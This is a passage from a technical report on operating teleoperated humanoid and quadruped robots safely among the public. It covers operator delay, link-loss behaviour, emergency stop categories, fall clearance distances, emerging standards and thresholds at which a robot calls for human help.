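| 2 m/s | 2.8 m | 10.2 m |

The robot then needs a further distance to come to a halt without falling.

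Under normal conditions the operator's reaction takes up 1.0 of the 1.4 seconds, so faster equipment can shorten the delay by at most 0.4 seconds. The one-second figure is an assumption. *ExtremControl* puts typical human reaction time at about 0.2 seconds, but an operator has to notice an unexpected event and judge it before acting. Even if the operator reacted in 0.2 seconds, the total delay would be 0.6 seconds, and a robot moving at two metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in that time. An operating company can measure its own operators' reaction times by inserting staged incidents into recorded video.

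The formula also leaves out the other party's movement. If a child runs at three metres per second towards a robot walking at one, the gap between them shrinks by 5.6 metres in 1.4 seconds.

*A novel platform for internet-based mobile robot systems* (2016) describes a robot whose video reached the user about two seconds late. At one metre per second, the robot could travel about two metres before a sudden obstacle appeared on the user's screen, so it needed to avoid obstacles by itself.

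Even a remote operator with no other requests waiting is therefore too slow to prevent a close-range collision or a fall. Onboard software must handle those, and also respond when a limb touches someone or the link fails. The operator can deal with problems that are visible well in advance, such as a crowd at the end of the street.

An older edition of Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* warns that Spot cannot detect cliff edges and may walk off them. A remote operator who sees the edge a second late may be too late to stop it. Unless the maker can show that a newer model detects drops, the company should fence off quays, platform edges and open stairwells or keep the robot away from them.

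### What the screen leaves out

A camera picture is flat, so operators find it hard to judge how far away an obstacle is. Glare and darkness make the picture less clear, and operators can't see anything outside the frame. If the robot has no microphones, they also can't hear a bicycle bell or a shout from behind it.

The operator of a tall humanoid has particular trouble seeing the area at the robot's feet. Suppose the camera is 1.7 metres above the ground and the lower edge of the picture points 35 degrees below horizontal. The operator then sees no ground closer than about 2.4 metres, and a dog 40 centimetres tall is completely hidden when it is closer than about 1.9 metres. Tilting the head down reveals the dog but hides what is further ahead. A small quadruped's low cameras may show an adult's legs but not the face or hands.

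The operator also can't feel contact. Someone holding a robot by the arm notices when it meets resistance, but a remote operator may see only that it has slowed down. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, Spot reports its joint positions, whether each foot appears to be touching the ground, and whether a camera has a fault. These signals help an operator recognise a stumble, but they don't show whether a leg is pressing against a person.

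### Better displays

Vay's control station addresses several of these problems. Hans and Adamy describe three screens, a display of the current latency, and headphones that play street noise from microphones outside the car. Blue lines show the car's planned path, with an extra metre marked on each side to help the driver keep clear of hazards such as opening car doors. A robot operator could use a similar margin to keep the machine away from people. Sound needs far less network capacity than video, so there is little reason to leave it out.

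More cameras widen the view, but they compete for the same upload capacity. Raw lidar data takes up even more of it. Fezeu and colleagues needed 277 megabits per second for one sensor, and the median delay was about six seconds. Even after they thinned the data heavily, the delay was about two seconds.

One way around this is to draw the lidar view on board and send it as ordinary video. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) tested such views on a car-sized vehicle with 18 participants, mostly students. Each drove a 40-metre obstacle course three times, once with cameras alone, once with lidar alone, and once with a front camera and a lidar view from above. They sat in the same car park as the vehicle, and a short-range transmitter carried the video instead of a mobile network.

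| View | Usability score out of 100 | Average time | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 64.7 | 149 s | 1.5 |
| Lidar | 51.1 | 168 s | 1.9 |
| Camera and lidar | 77.9 | 144 s | 1.6 |

Participants rated the combined view most usable and finished significantly faster with it than with lidar alone. They were also slightly faster with it than with the cameras, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither were any of the differences in collisions. The paper concludes that the combined view maximises safety margins, but the collision counts do not support this.

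The lidar display also filtered out points less than 0.2 metres above the ground to keep the picture clear. On a pavement, a similar filter might remove a kerb or a small dog lying down. A company that adopts a lidar overlay should test it with low objects.

A predictive display is meant to compensate for delay by showing where the robot probably is now. The simplest version draws a marker or outline over the delayed image, based on the robot's known movement. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) notes that these overlays do not recover the visual information lost through the delay. Newer systems use video models to generate the missing view, but that view can show only what the model predicts is in the street.

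There is encouraging evidence that prediction helps operators cope with delay when the surroundings stay still. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 people performed remote scans with a preview image, and their effort and completion times did not differ significantly between no delay and a 500-millisecond delay. But a blood vessel stays in roughly the same place, while a child who steps out during the delay appears in neither the old picture nor the prediction. Prediction can therefore make steering smoother, but it does not justify letting the robot walk faster near people.

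### When the link fails

A heartbeat is a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals to confirm that the link works. If none arrives within a set period, called the time-out, the robot must begin its fallback behaviour on its own.

According to Boston Dynamics, Spot's software stop requires every registered stop device to keep checking in with the robot, and cuts power to the motors if one fails to do so. An abrupt power cut makes the robot drop, so the company recommends sitting it down first. It also advises developers to send commands that expire quickly and repeat them continuously, so that the robot stops if the commands stop arriving.

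Under the time-outs in the older manual, Spot sat down three seconds after losing contact with its controller and switched off its motors after eight. If the last walking command remained valid for those three seconds, the robot could cover 4.8 metres at top speed.

A sudden stop can also be dangerous. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated remotely driven cars that braked after losing their connection, using about 186,000 starting situations from recorded urban traffic. They found high rates of rear-end collisions, because a driver behind cannot foresee the failure. The simulation tests whether such crashes are plausible and does not predict how often they would happen. On a pavement, the person close behind a robot may be a cyclist or someone looking at a phone. A robot that stops on a crossing blocks traffic.

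One proposed remedy for cars is the "free corridor". The display shows the path the vehicle would follow if the connection failed, and the operator keeps that path clear. This doesn't protect people behind the vehicle, and someone can still step into the corridor at the last moment. For a walking robot, the corridor should also include room for a fall.

The following sequence is a reasonable starting point for a robot that walks at one metre per second and receives ten heartbeats a second. The times are proposals for testing, not measured safety limits.

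| Time since last heartbeat | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.3 s | Slow to 0.5 m/s, and show a warning light |
| 1 s | Stop walking and take up a stable posture |
| 10 s | Keep waiting, and alert the attendant or field staff by a separate route |
| Link returns | Stay still until an operator has seen a current picture and taken control |

The robot would walk about 0.65 metres before it began to stop. If it loses the link on a crossing, it may need to continue to the far kerb, but it should do so only if its own sensors can confirm that the way is clear. A robot that can't confirm this should cross only with an attendant.

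The control station should send the age of the latest displayed frame with each heartbeat, and the operator should have to hold down a switch while the robot moves, because a heartbeat alone does not show that the picture is current or that anyone is at the controls. The robot can then slow down as the picture ages. To keep d at 1.4 metres, it would have to slow from 1 metre per second to 0.67 at a video delay of one second, and to 0.27 at four seconds.

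On a public street, Spot's automatic return is better left off by default, because retreating is riskier than waiting. The function lets Spot walk back along its recent path after losing contact, but Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* warns that this can endanger anyone nearby. The distance setting limits how far Spot may end up from its starting point, so it may walk considerably further on a winding path. If it becomes trapped, it may keep trying until its battery runs low. The function works only for the user who enabled it, so a new operator has to enable it again after a shift change.

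Someone beside the robot also needs a way to stop it without a network. Spot has a button at the rear of its body that cuts power to the motors, according to *E-Stop*, a page for users of DroneDeploy's software. The attendant has to reach the robot to press the button, and must know that the robot may drop.

Sensors and computers that the buyer adds need heartbeats too. On Spot, an added device can register to have its heartbeats monitored, and the robot raises a fault if the device stops sending them. Boston Dynamics leaves developers to decide how their software responds. If an added lidar is part of the safety system, its failure should stop the robot, not just be logged.

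### Who can issue commands

A secure command channel needs authentication to verify who sent a command and encryption to prevent outsiders from reading it. The robot should also reject commands that are too old, so that neither a network fault nor an attacker can make it act on them. These measures can't stop someone from jamming the radio link, which is another reason the robot must be safe when it loses the link.

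Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024) states that Spot cryptographically verifies all executable software before running it and encrypts stored customer data. These are the manufacturer's own claims, so a buyer should also ask for independent test results.

Researchers have found serious security weaknesses in commercial legged robots. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that Unitree's G1 has sophisticated protection, including two layers of encryption, but also critical vulnerabilities. In September 2025, other researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree models. Attackers could use it to take control of one robot and spread to others, according to the OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* (2025).

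Unitree responded on 29 September that it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). But Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of a robot security company, claimed that Unitree had ignored earlier disclosures and repeated attempts to contact it, PC Gamer reported.

Unitree responded better to a later case. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme reported further flaws in the G1 in 2026. Unitree patched one in its cloud service within about two months and paid him $5,000, and he called the collaboration close to ideal, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. But a cloud patch does not fix the software on the robot. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that it could not confirm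 that any firmware release fixed the two sets of flaws in the EDU version. An operating company should ask the maker which version fixes each known flaw, and check that every robot runs that version before it goes out.

According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Mayoral-Vilches recommends connecting Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and switching off Bluetooth until a fix is available. This advice suits a laboratory better than a street patrol, because a remote operator needs an outside connection. The company operating the robot can route that connection through a gateway it controls and block all others. If the robot cannot work this way, it should stay indoors until the maker has fixed it.

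The company also needs a list of everyone who can send commands. Besides the operator and the attendant, the list may include the maker, the software supplier, a cloud service and former employees whose accounts still work. Only one of them should be able to move the robot at a time, and the display should show which one. More of them can be allowed to stop it, so that an attendant never has to wait for the remote operator to give up control.

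## Stopping a robot that has to keep its balance

Pressing the stop button on a conveyor belt or a robot arm bolted to the floor nearly always makes it safer, because the machine stays where it is when the power goes off. A humanoid, however, stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. If an attendant cuts the power because a child has run up to the robot, the robot may collapse on the child.

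A humanoid robot can still fall after its joints are locked. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, explains that a fixed arm is conventionally made safe by braking its joints and cutting its power. A humanoid with locked joints stays in whatever pose it was in, and the report advises assuming that this pose is unstable. The humanoids in the group's survey average 163 cm and 66 kg, and nearly all have hard shells. One that fell could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

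Take a smaller robot of 35 kg and 1.3 m, about the size of Unitree's G1. If its centre of mass is halfway up, at 0.65 m, a fall from standing releases at most

E = mass × g × height = 35 × 9.81 × 0.65 ≈ 220 joules

which is the energy of a 35 kg sack dropped from 65 cm. Walking at one metre per second adds only about 18 joules. The same calculation for a robot of 70 kg and 1.82 m gives about 625 joules.

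### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens to the power | Effect on a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop removes power from the motors immediately | The robot collapses, or topples stiffly if brakes lock its joints |
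| 1 | The motors keep power until the machine has stopped, then lose it | The robot can finish a step and sit down before the power goes off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the motors keep their power | The robot stands still and continues to balance |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop works well as a pause, for example while a pushchair passes. The robot can still move or fall during it, so a pause button does not replace an emergency stop.

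For an upright humanoid, a category 1 stop is usually the better choice. But it relies on the balance software, which may be what has failed, so a separate circuit should cut the power if the robot hasn't reached a stable posture within a few seconds. By then the robot may at least be closer to the ground. An attendant also needs a way to cut the power immediately when movement is more dangerous than a fall, such as when an arm is crushing someone's hand.

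Once a robot is lying on the ground, the argument against a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, mostly no longer applies. *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục*, a report in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, describes a humanoid that fell on its back during a test at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing and kept thrashing its arms and legs. Staff held it down by hand instead of using a stop control. The newspaper blamed a failed control link for the loss of balance, but that can't be the whole explanation if the robot balanced with its onboard software, as humanoids normally do. Whatever the cause, a category 0 stop would have ended the thrashing without making the robot fall, because it was already on the ground.

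Software can detect that a robot is lying down and cut its power automatically. The attendant still has to know whether the joints go limp or lock when the power is cut, because that determines how to free a person trapped underneath.

### Standing still, stepping, kneeling, sitting and falling

A category 1 stop does not specify how the robot comes to rest. Freezing is the simplest method, but it works only when both feet are on the ground and the robot has almost no momentum. A robot that froze halfway through a stride would tip over. Prather and Keller describe a better method for when a person comes close. The robot keeps balancing without taking significant steps, and it holds a pose that would make it fall away from the person if the power failed.

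A robot that is walking or has been shoved usually needs a step or two to recover its balance. Those steps need clear floor, and the robot may step on someone's foot or on a dog. Machine safety standards commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid may have to recoil or swing part of its body to stay upright. Someone has to judge in advance which of those movements are acceptable in a crowd.

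If kneeling lowers the 35 kg robot's centre of mass to 0.4 metres, the energy a fall would release drops from 220 to about 140 joules. Sitting on the ground lowers it further and is the best posture for switching off, but it takes time and needs level space behind the robot. The hips and knees can trap fingers as they bend, so the attendant should move people back before the robot kneels or sits.

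A controlled fall is the last resort. The robot accepts that it can't recover and tries to choose how it lands.

A reasonable stopping sequence is for the robot to slow down, put both feet on the ground and stand still. If nobody clears it to continue within a few seconds, it sits down and switches off. The fall software takes over only if the robot has already lost its balance.

Quadrupeds are easier to stop safely than humanoids because their bodies are low, they have four points of support, and they can usually lie down before the power goes off. If someone cuts the power while the 33.8 kg Spot is standing and its centre of mass falls by an assumed 0.3 metres, the drop releases about 100 joules, mostly onto the ground beneath it. A hand or a small dog under the belly would still be in danger. On stairs or a steep ramp, a quadruped may slide if it lies down, so it should either finish the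 climb or descent first or not start it.

### Predicting a fall and softening the landing

A stiff body 1.3 metres tall with evenly spread mass takes about 1.1 seconds to hit the ground from a five-degree lean. A remote stop command takes about 1.4 seconds, so only onboard software can respond in time.

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such software for the G1. A small neural network checks the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements 50 times a second. When it predicts an unavoidable fall, a second program takes over from the walking controller to reduce the damage. The team trained and validated the predictor on 81,920 simulated walks that ended in falls caused by shoves, slips, trips, sensor noise, delays and incorrect physical settings.

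The chosen predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and misclassified 0.06 per cent of stable states as falls. A more sensitive version gave 0.70 seconds of warning but misclassified 0.16 per cent. For a robot that checks its balance 50 times a second, an error rate of 0.06 per cent would mean 108 errors an hour. The rate of false alarms in ordinary walking is probably far lower, because the team was deliberately destabilising its simulated robots and errors tend to come in clusters. Controlled pushes on a real G1 produced no false alarms. But any false alarm could make a stable robot throw itself to the ground, so a buyer should ask for the number of false alarms per hour of normal walking.

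The team then compared four responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In damping mode, the joints resist movement but don't hold a position.

| Response to the fall | Average peak contact force | Contact with protected parts, such as head and hands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Damping mode | 3,138 N | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

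The paper's headline reduction of 68 per cent is relative to a robot that keeps trying to walk. The reduction from SafeFall is 59 per cent relative to damping mode, a more realistic alternative.

On the real robot, the peak impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts) was 286 newton-seconds, 22 per cent lower than the 367 in damping mode. Both values look high, since a 35 kg body falling from standing lands with only about 125 newton-seconds of momentum. The relative difference is therefore more informative than the absolute numbers, and it is much smaller than the headline suggests.

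None of this measures what happens to a person near the robot. During training, Meng and colleagues penalised impacts to the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as impacts to the shins and shoulders, and penalised impacts to the torso and thighs half as heavily as those to the shins and shoulders. The robot learned to land on its sturdy parts, which would do the most harm if they landed on a child. It may also stretch out its arms or rotate its waist by 180 degrees, sweeping through more space than a limp robot would. The software uses only internal sensors, so it cannot detect where people are standing. It works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, not on stairs or ledges.

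Concern for the hardware is common in this research. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that people protect the head first and may sacrifice an arm or leg, but a broken wrist or knee puts a commercial robot out of service. The robot's rigid metal body also absorbs little of the impact. The researchers let simulated robots try many ways of falling and rewarded those that caused the least damage to the robot.

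*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a single program for preventing a fall, softening the impact and getting up again. The team trained it with a few human demonstrations and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. When they unbalanced a real G1, it turned onto its side, cushioned the landing with an arm and stood up. The cushioning might help a bystander a little, but getting up promptly is a disadvantage on a pavement, because nobody has checked the area first.

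To protect bystanders, a robot needs to detect people and fall away from them. Prather and Keller suggest testing this by knocking the robot off balance and checking whether it falls in a predetermined direction. They also list soft contact surfaces, a low centre of gravity and airbags as ways to reduce harm. Until a maker can show results from such a test, the operating company should assume that its robot can fall in any direction.

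### How much space to keep clear

The clearance distance has three parts:

clearance = reach of the falling body + speed × delay before the robot reacts + distance it needs to halt

If the 1.3-metre robot falls, it can reach about 1.3 metres from its feet, because its body pivots around them. At one metre per second, it also travels 1.4 metres before a late remote command takes effect. Assuming it needs another 0.3 metres to halt, the total distance is 3 metres.

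Prather and Keller give a similar example, in which the protected area has a radius equal to the robot's height and changes shape with the robot's velocity. They present it as an illustration, not a recommended standard.

The table shows how the distance changes with the robot's speed and with who or what triggers the stop. It assumes delays of 1.4 seconds for the remote operator, 1.1 for an attendant with a handset and 0.1 for onboard software. It also assumes that the robot always takes 0.6 seconds to halt, covering 0.3 metres in that time if it was moving at one metre per second.

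| Stop triggered by | 2 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | 4.7 m | 3.0 m | 2.2 m |
| Attendant | 4.1 m | 2.7 m | 2.0 m |
| Onboard software | 2.1 m | 1.7 m | 1.5 m |

At one metre per second, having the robot decide when to stop, rather than a remote operator, reduces the clearance needed by 1.3 metres. Halving the speed as well reduces it by only another 0.2 metres. Without a reliable onboard stop, halving the speed matters more, because it reduces the clearance needed with a remote operator by more than 0.8 metres. Even with both measures, the robot needs at least 1.3 metres of clearance, because it can fall over while standing still. A speed limit also barely reduces the energy of the fall, nearly all of which comes from the robot's height.

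Keeping three metres clear on every side requires a strip six metres wide, and few pavements are that wide. The company can fence off part of a square, walk the robot at quiet hours, or use a slow robot with a tested onboard stop, which needs a strip only about three metres wide. It can also use a quadruped instead. If the site allows none of these, a humanoid of this size shouldn't walk there among the public.

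The figures are minimums. Raised arms extend the robot's reach, and a robot that staggers before it falls lands further away. If the video is four seconds old, the remote operator's distance at one metre per second grows from 3 to 6.7 metres. Like the late-command distance, the figures don't account for bystanders' movement.

### The technical standards in late 2026

No finished international standard covers stopping a humanoid on a street. The closest project is ISO 25785-1, which deals with industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, on two legs, four legs or wheels. By mid-2026 ISO had opened consultation on a committee draft (ISO stage 30.20), so the text may change considerably. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the standard in Europe.

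Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the American automation association A3, expects the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots to be published around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Franklin named falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the standard has to address.

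Even the finished standard will not cover most of the robots this report discusses. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls, so a teleoperated humanoid in a shopping street is excluded for both reasons.

For other settings, the draft refers to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots that assist people and requires designers to minimise instability from failures or reasonably foreseeable misuse. But Prather and Keller observe that for stability it cites wheelchair standards, and that it doesn't address machines that balance themselves. A certificate under ISO 13482 is therefore weak evidence that a humanoid will stop safely. The buyer should ask which edition the certificate refers to and what fall tests the maker ran.

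Prather and Keller also explain why ordinary reliability ratings are not enough to assess a humanoid's balance. Functional safety standards rate a protective function partly by the hourly rate of dangerous failures in its components, but a humanoid can slip on wet leaves and fall even when every component works. The study group wants tests that measure how often a robot keeps its balance or reaches a safe posture under defined disturbances. When the group wrote its report in September 2025, no published standard test methods specifically covered humanoids.

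China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026) lists five technical parts, which cover general principles, perception, decision-making, motion control and task performance, plus a specification for simulation tests.

The motion-control part contains the figures most relevant to stopping. E Lei, whose organisation, the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, led the drafting of that part, explained them in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026):

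| Provision | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | at most 0.5 m/s, recommended | about half an adult's strolling pace |
| Update of the robot's own joint and posture data | at least 200 Hz | a new reading every 5 ms |
| Whole-body motion computation | "shall" take at most 20 ms | at least 50 new solutions a second |
| Control cycle of each joint | "should" take at most 1 ms | at least 1,000 corrections a second |

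Beijing Daily calls the speed limit both a recommendation and a "safety red line", but it is not a legal limit. It is still a sensible speed, as the clearance table shows. The timing figures are basic requirements for walking. E Lei said that below 200 hertz a humanoid can hardly move, or moves awkwardly. A robot that meets these requirements can sense and correct a stumble quickly, but it may still not sit down safely when someone presses stop.

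How far a provision binds a maker depends on the status of the whole document and the wording of the provision. 金融界 describes the motion-control and task-performance parts as recommended national standards, and *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), an article on the trade portal RFID世界网, describes all six that way. A maker may therefore sell a robot that doesn't comply, unless a law, permit or contract requires it to. A maker that claims to comply has to meet every provision worded with "shall", such as the 20-millisecond limit, while those worded with "should" are advice.

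| Document | Status | Force for a humanoid on a street |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | committee draft by mid-2026 | none yet, and its scope excludes public places |
| ISO 13482 | published | voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| IEEE study group report | published in September 2025 | advice to those who write standards |
| China's six standards | in force from 1 April 2027 | recommended unless a law, permit or contract requires them |

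Voluntary standards can become binding in practice. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that companies have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification. A city can also make the 0.5 m/s limit and a specific stopping posture conditions of a trial permit.

China's science ministry also issued ethical guidelines for robot development in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*. They call for robots that humans can stop at any time, with mechanisms for manual intervention and for transferring control. Cutting the power would meet that description even if the robot then fell on somebody. The industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), but it is not yet in force.

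### Testing every stop before a shift

The attendant should test every stop control before the robot operates in public, whatever certificates the robot has. The test area needs at least the clearance calculated for a remote stop and a surface similar to the route's. The following checks are a proposal based on the hazards above.

| Control | How to test it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Attendant's handset | Press stop while the robot walks at working speed | It halts within the planned distance and takes up a stable posture |
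| Remote operator's stop | Give the operator a visible signal on camera and time the response | The same, with a total delay no longer than the one assumed in the clearance |
| Power button on the body | Press it while the robot is seated, or hangs from a hoist | The motors lose power immediately |
| Hold-down switch | Release it during slow walking | The robot stops without a further command |
| Communication link | Disconnect the control station during slow walking | The robot slows, stops and waits, even after the link returns |
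| Onboard obstacle stop | Push a padded dummy into the robot's path, once at adult height and once at dog height | The robot stops before contact |
| Added safety sensor | Unplug it | The robot stops, or refuses to start walking |

After each stop, the attendant resets the control, checks that the robot stays still until it receives a new command to move, and records the stopping distance. If that distance grows from week to week, a worn foot or a software change may be the cause, and the company has to increase the clearance or repair the robot.

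Testing a real fall before every shift would wear out the robot. Instead, the company should ask the maker to repeat fall tests on mats after any update to the balance or fall software, and should keep the old version on street robots until it has the results.

If any one control fails, the robot is not sent out, even if all the others work, because in an emergency the attendant will use whichever control is closest.

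## Deciding when a human must step in

The operating company needs written rules that tie each signal to a response. Operators and attendants who are told only to "watch the robot" have to guess when to act, and their guesses will differ. An intervention threshold is the condition, such as a distance or an uncertainty score, at which the robot must slow, stop or call a human.

### A ladder of responses

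The responses below run roughly from the least to the most disruptive.

| Response | What happens | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | The robot drops to 0.5 m/s or less | Onboard software, attendant, remote operator |
| Stop | The robot halts in a stable posture | The same, and any bystander who asks |
| Warn | A light or voice asks people to keep their distance | Onboard software, attendant, remote operator |
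| Ask for advice | The robot stays still and sends a question | Onboard software |
| Hand over | A human takes control of the robot's movement | Onboard software, attendant, remote operator |
| Withdraw | The robot leaves, or staff carry it away | Attendant, remote operator, or a fixed rule such as low battery |

The robot can go straight to any of these responses. If two rules apply at once, it follows the stricter one. Slowing, stopping and warning must work without a human, because a remote operator may respond too late.

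The rules also need a condition for restarting. A robot that stops when someone is 3.8 metres away and restarts at 3.9 metres would keep stopping and starting beside a family. It should wait until the way has been clear for a few seconds and, after a handover, until the operator approves.

### Setting the triggers

The clearance distance leaves out other people's movement, so the stop distance has to add it:

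stop distance = clearance + person's speed × (delay + time to halt)

With an onboard stop, the 1.3-metre humanoid needs 0.7 seconds to react and halt, and the person keeps approaching during that time.

| Person ahead | Robot walking at 0.5 m/s | Robot walking at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.5 m | 1.7 m |
| Adult walking towards it at 1.4 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.7 m |
| Child running towards it at 3 m/s | 3.6 m | 3.8 m |
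| Cyclist approaching at 4 m/s | 4.3 m | 4.5 m |

At these distances, the robot stops just as the person comes close enough for it to fall on them. A child who keeps running will still end up beside it, so the robot should also warn people. Its sensors must also detect people from far enough away. Spot's depth cameras reach about two metres, but a running child covers 2.1 metres in 0.7 seconds. A robot with the same delays that relied on those cameras alone would react too late.

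The next table proposes starting values for the other triggers. The company should test them on its own route.

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Person approaching | Twice the stop distance, then the stop distance | Slow, then stop and warn |
| Child or animal in view | Within 10 m | Slow, and use the stop distance for a running child |
| Crowd | Less than 3 m of free width ahead | Stop and ask for another route; if people surround the robot, warn them and call the attendant |
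| Unfamiliar terrain | Two foot slips within 10 m, or a surface outside the approved route | Stop and ask for advice |
| Loss of position | Estimated error above 0.5 m | Stop and ask for advice; hand over if the error persists for a minute |
| Weak link | Video more than 1 s old | Slow; stop if heartbeats fail |
| Low battery | Twice the charge needed to walk back | Withdraw |
| Spoken request | Anyone tells the robot to stop | Stop, and connect the person to an operator |

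The battery threshold for turning back depends on the route. If a G1 runs for two hours on a charge, a 600-metre walk back at 0.5 metres per second takes 20 minutes and uses about 17 per cent of the battery. The robot should turn back when about a third of the charge remains.

Anyone should be able to stop the robot by speaking to it, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. Only staff should be able to restart it. Speech recognition can fail in traffic noise, so the operator should also listen through the robot's microphones and treat an unclear shout as a request to stop. If pranksters keep stopping the robot, it should leave the area.

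### How a robot can measure its own doubt

A robot can measure distance and battery charge fairly directly, but it can less easily detect that its own software has misjudged a scene.

One sign of trouble is disagreement between repeated plans. The software can plan the next movement many times from the same picture and check how much the results differ, but this takes time. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports 224 milliseconds for a method that generated 32 plans, compared with 67 milliseconds for planning once. Comparing each new plan with the unfinished part of the previous one takes less computation. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses sudden differences between the two as a warning sign, along with frozen or unusually large movements.

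Another sign is unfamiliarity. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a detector that learns what camera images and robot states look like in successful runs and raises an alarm when new ones differ too much. It needs no recorded failures, which is useful for a new robot. But an unfamiliar scene can be harmless, such as a snow-covered street where the robot can still walk safely.

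None of these scores directly gives the probability that the robot is wrong. For example, a language model can give a bad plan a high confidence score. Someone has to calibrate each score by comparing it with the outcomes of past cases.

### Asking for help when more than one action remains

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, offered an early solution for robots that plan with a language model. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that selects a set of possible answers so that the set misses the right one no more often than a chosen error rate. It works as follows:

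1. Collect past cases, for example 400, and label the correct next action in each.
2. Have the language model propose four actions for each case, and add a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Record the model's confidence in the correct action and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model had little confidence in the right answer.
3. Choose an error rate, such as 15 per cent. Sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 340.85, rounded up to 341. This score is q.
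4. In a new situation, keep every action in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human, who chooses an action or halts the robot.

Suppose q is 0.8, so the robot keeps actions with a confidence of at least 0.2. At a blocked pavement, the model gives 0.48 to waiting, 0.31 to passing on the left, 0.12 to using the cycle lane, 0.07 to turning back and 0.02 to the unlisted option. Waiting and passing on the left both remain, so the robot asks a human for help.

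Ren and colleagues also made the threshold slightly stricter, so the promised success rate holds with 99 per cent certainty for a given set of past cases.

In an office kitchen test with a target success rate of 85 per cent, a mobile robot using KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent when it never asked for help. It completed only 76 per cent of the tasks because KnowNo doesn't account for dropped objects or failed grasps. The robot asked for help in 67 per cent of trials. In a sorting task with several steps, it asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A robot that asked this often on a street would need its own operator almost full-time.

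The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the past cases, that the description given to the language model includes every relevant object, and that the human answers correctly. It is also an average, so if dogs appear in 5 per cent of cases, the robot could choose wrongly every time it met one and still reach its overall target of 85 per cent.

Changing conditions on a street soon violate the first assumption. The company may have collected its cases in spring, before the schools closed, a market opened or roadworks pushed cyclists onto the pavement. The calculation still produces a threshold, but the real error rate may be much higher than the rate the company chose. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that errors in predicting where pedestrians will walk can change substantially when a crowd moves differently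 from the crowds in the training data.

Adaptive methods update the threshold as the robot works. When pedestrians stray from their predicted paths, the robot enlarges the area where it expects them to walk. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to use such estimates. It succeeded in 96.93 per cent of trials with familiar crowd behaviour, which still leaves about three failures in every 100. They report that it also coped much better than earlier methods when people changed speed or walked in groups. But an adaptive method must observe errors before it can correct for them, and the first error may cause a collision.

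A company that uses a calibrated threshold should recalibrate it after every software update and before the robot enters a new area. The company should also have staff review a sample of the robot's unassisted decisions each week. If the robot is wrong more often than the chosen error rate allows, an attendant should accompany it until the company recalibrates the threshold.

### What newer failure detectors catch

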